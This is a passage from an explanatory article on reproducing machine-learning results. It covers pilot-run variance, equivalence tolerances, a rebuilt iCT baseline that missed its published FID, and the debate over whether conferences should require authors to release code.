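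A group that doesn't know the spread can estimate it from a pilot of four to six runs per method, but small pilots often underestimate it. Knopov and Shvai tested this with 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their seeds. Experiments planned from five-run pilots passed 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised the pass rate to 78–80% but required about 50% more runs.

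A rebuild can pass the test and still differ from the original in important ways. In the image-model experiment, the score was an average over five test sets, and on two of them the methods differed by more than the tolerance, but in opposite directions. A rebuild that occasionally fails to train can also pass. If one run in 20 fails, five runs will include no failures 77% of the time.

The tolerance is a judgement, and readers may disagree with it. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) recommends repeating the test with a range of tolerances. In the film example, the five-run rebuild passes at any tolerance above about 0.45 points, so a reader who would accept only 0.3 can see that the evidence is insufficient.

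### A rebuild that missed by a small amount

A rebuild that misses the published score can still be useful if researchers disclose the shortfall. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) disclosed such a shortfall in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, a study of models that generate images by removing noise. The network normally receives the noise level as an extra input, which is called noise conditioning. The researchers removed that input from several models and measured the change in FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones (lower is better).

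One of the models, iCT, had no public code. The researchers followed all the settings in its paper, but their best FID was 2.59, compared with the published 2.46. They argued that their comparison was still meaningful because they wanted to measure the effect of noise conditioning, not to get the best possible score. Their results for three models allow a test of that argument:

| Model | Published FID | FID when rerun | FID without noise conditioning | Change |
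|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCT | 2.46 | 2.59 | 3.57 | +0.98 |
| EDM, on images of faces | 2.39 | 2.64 | 3.59 | +0.95 |
| 1-RF | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.63 | +0.10 |

The argument holds for the direction of the iCT result. Both versions use the same rebuilt code, so an error that affects them equally cancels out, and the difference between their scores is more than seven times the rebuild's shortfall from the published score. If fixing the rebuild brought the normal version to the published 2.46, the same fix would have to improve the version without noise conditioning by more than 1.11 to reverse the result.

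The size of the change is less certain. Earlier work found iCT very sensitive to how it receives the noise level, so the rebuild may be missing a detail in the part being tested. If fixing that detail helped only the normal version, the change would be 1.11 instead of 0.98. However, Sun and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters only with noise conditioning, which probably makes removing it look more harmful than it is.

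For 1-RF, the change in score from removing noise conditioning is smaller than the amount by which the iCT rebuild missed the original's score, so an error of that size on one side of the comparison could have reversed the result. The 1-RF rebuild scored slightly better than the original, but the finding is still fragile because removing noise conditioning improved the score with two other procedures for generating the images.

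The EDM result also shows that a shortfall doesn't prove a rebuild has a mistake. The researchers ran EDM's official code and missed the published score by 0.25, almost twice the iCT shortfall. They suspect random variation or different software versions.

This defence doesn't work for most benchmark comparisons, because a new model and a rebuilt baseline rarely share all their code. A shortfall in the rebuild then worsens only the baseline's score. For instance, a new model with an FID of 2.50 would beat the rebuilt iCT but lose to the published one.

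### What a results row should contain

Sun and colleagues printed the published and reproduced scores side by side, which lets readers make this kind of check. A full results row would also include the tuning budget, the known deviations and the effect of any choices that remain unknown. For the film example, the rows might look like this, with averages and standard deviations over five runs:

| Model and dataset | Reported | Rebuilt or new run | Tuning | Known deviations | Range over unknown choices |
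|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model, its own dataset | 31.0 | 30.9 ± 0.3 | Published settings | Newer software library | 30.3–30.9 |
| 2022 model, new dataset | None | 29.9 ± 0.3 | 50 trials | Newer software library | 29.4–29.9 |
| New model, new dataset | None | 30.5 ± 0.3 | 50 trials | None | None |

The number of unwatched films the 2022 model draws for each watched one is unknown, so the group tried one, four and ten and reported the highest-scoring option as the baseline. A copied score belongs only in the "Reported" column, so readers can't mistake it for a new run.

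The new model's lead is now 0.6 points instead of the original 2.6. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the equivalence test didn't rule out that the rebuild is up to 0.45 points weaker than the original. If the rebuild were that much weaker on the new dataset too, the new model's lead over the original would be only 0.15 points. The tolerance of 0.5 points was reasonable for an expected lead of two points but is too loose for a lead of 0.6. The group can claim that its model beat the rebuild, but not that it would beat the original 2022 model.

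### Whether to make code release compulsory

Much of this work would be unnecessary if authors had to publish working code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the database conference VLDB requires code submission, while most large machine-learning conferences only encourage it. They also know researchers who refuse to compare their models with those from any paper that lacks code.

The main evidence for a requirement is that Gundersen and colleagues reproduced papers far more often when code was available. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) applied the success rates from that study to the whole field. They used language models to analyse 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share of empirical papers with open code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible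 papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period. But they assume that the success rates from 22 older papers apply to every year and conference, so their estimate mostly reflects the increase in sharing.

Coakley and colleagues also examined whether reproducibility checklists, which ask authors what they have documented and shared, made a difference. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by about 5.0 percentage points a year before the conference introduced its checklist in 2019 and by 4.9 points a year afterward, so the checklist doesn't seem to have sped up code sharing. A strict requirement to release code might have a different effect, because authors can complete a checklist without releasing anything.

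Enforcing a requirement would also mean having someone check the links. Coakley and colleagues found that 69% of empirical papers in 2024 documented open code, while Hicsonmez and colleagues found that 40% to 50% of papers had public code, depending on the conference. The studies cover partly different conferences, and only the first excludes theoretical papers, but part of the difference may also come from papers that promise code and link to an empty repository.

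Raff, who avoided official code in his own rebuilds, opposes requiring authors to release code. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) argue that science depends on obtaining results independently rather than rerunning the authors' code, and that easy access to code can hinder this. Without code, other researchers have to rebuild the method from the paper. Methods that only their authors can get to work then fall out of use, and authors whose work nobody can rebuild have a reason to correct their description. When code is available, authors can leave important details out of the paper, and reviewers may run the program without checking that it matches the text.

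Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. Researchers used and studied the released code for six years before anyone publicly documented that its steps differ from those in the paper. Raff and Farris think the field might have understood the method sooner without the released code.

The example also supports the opposite view, because nobody could have found the mismatch without the code. Researchers would have known only that their rebuilds didn't work. Withholding code doesn't reliably force authors to clarify a paper either, as the years of argument over Google's chip-placement method show. Raff and Farris acknowledge having no strong evidence that withholding code helps, and they don't oppose voluntary release. They want conferences to create tracks for research on reproducibility and give reviewers clear standards for judging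 it.

Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, makes a similar case about simulations of interacting agents. People who have read the code tend to assume that ambiguous sentences in the paper describe what the code does, so they may not notice the ambiguity. People who rebuild the model from the text get different results and have to keep searching for the reason. Chanda considers it almost impossible for a faulty model to pass this test. That is too optimistic for machine learning, where the faulty rebuild of LeWorldModel passed one of the original paper's checks. Chanda also notes that the original code can help locate a problem once a rebuild has failed.

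These arguments are stronger when the goal is to understand a method than when it is to compare methods fairly. Many independent rebuilds may eventually show which details matter, but until then each one can make a new model appear to beat the original method when it doesn't. Researchers can both learn from a rebuild and make a fair comparison if they rebuild from the paper first and then check the result against the official code, which requires that code to be public.

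Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will agree on a strict requirement, since some authors can't release code for commercial, legal or privacy reasons. They propose that authors instead submit with each paper the training and test logs for the main experiments, and the model's saved predictions with a short program that calculates the scores from them. Reviewers would check this evidence against the paper, and the conference would publish a label such as "consistent with paper" or "inconclusive". Later authors could then list verified and unverified results separately in their comparisons.

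In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking the scores took about five minutes with a short program and 45 to 60 minutes with a longer one. The proposal therefore takes much less time than a full code review, but it proves less. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the predictions and that the checks may miss training on test data.

For rebuilt baselines, logs would be more useful than predictions. Recalculating a score from the predictions can expose an error in the metric, but it can't expose a badly rebuilt baseline, whose predictions are real but worse than they should be. Logs could reveal that the baseline trained for a tenth as long as the new model or had only one tuning trial. The proposed logs cover the experiments behind a paper's main claims, but the proposal doesn't specifically mention baselines. It would help most if conferences made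 clear that the logs should cover every baseline the authors ran, and asked for the baseline code wherever the authors are free to share it.
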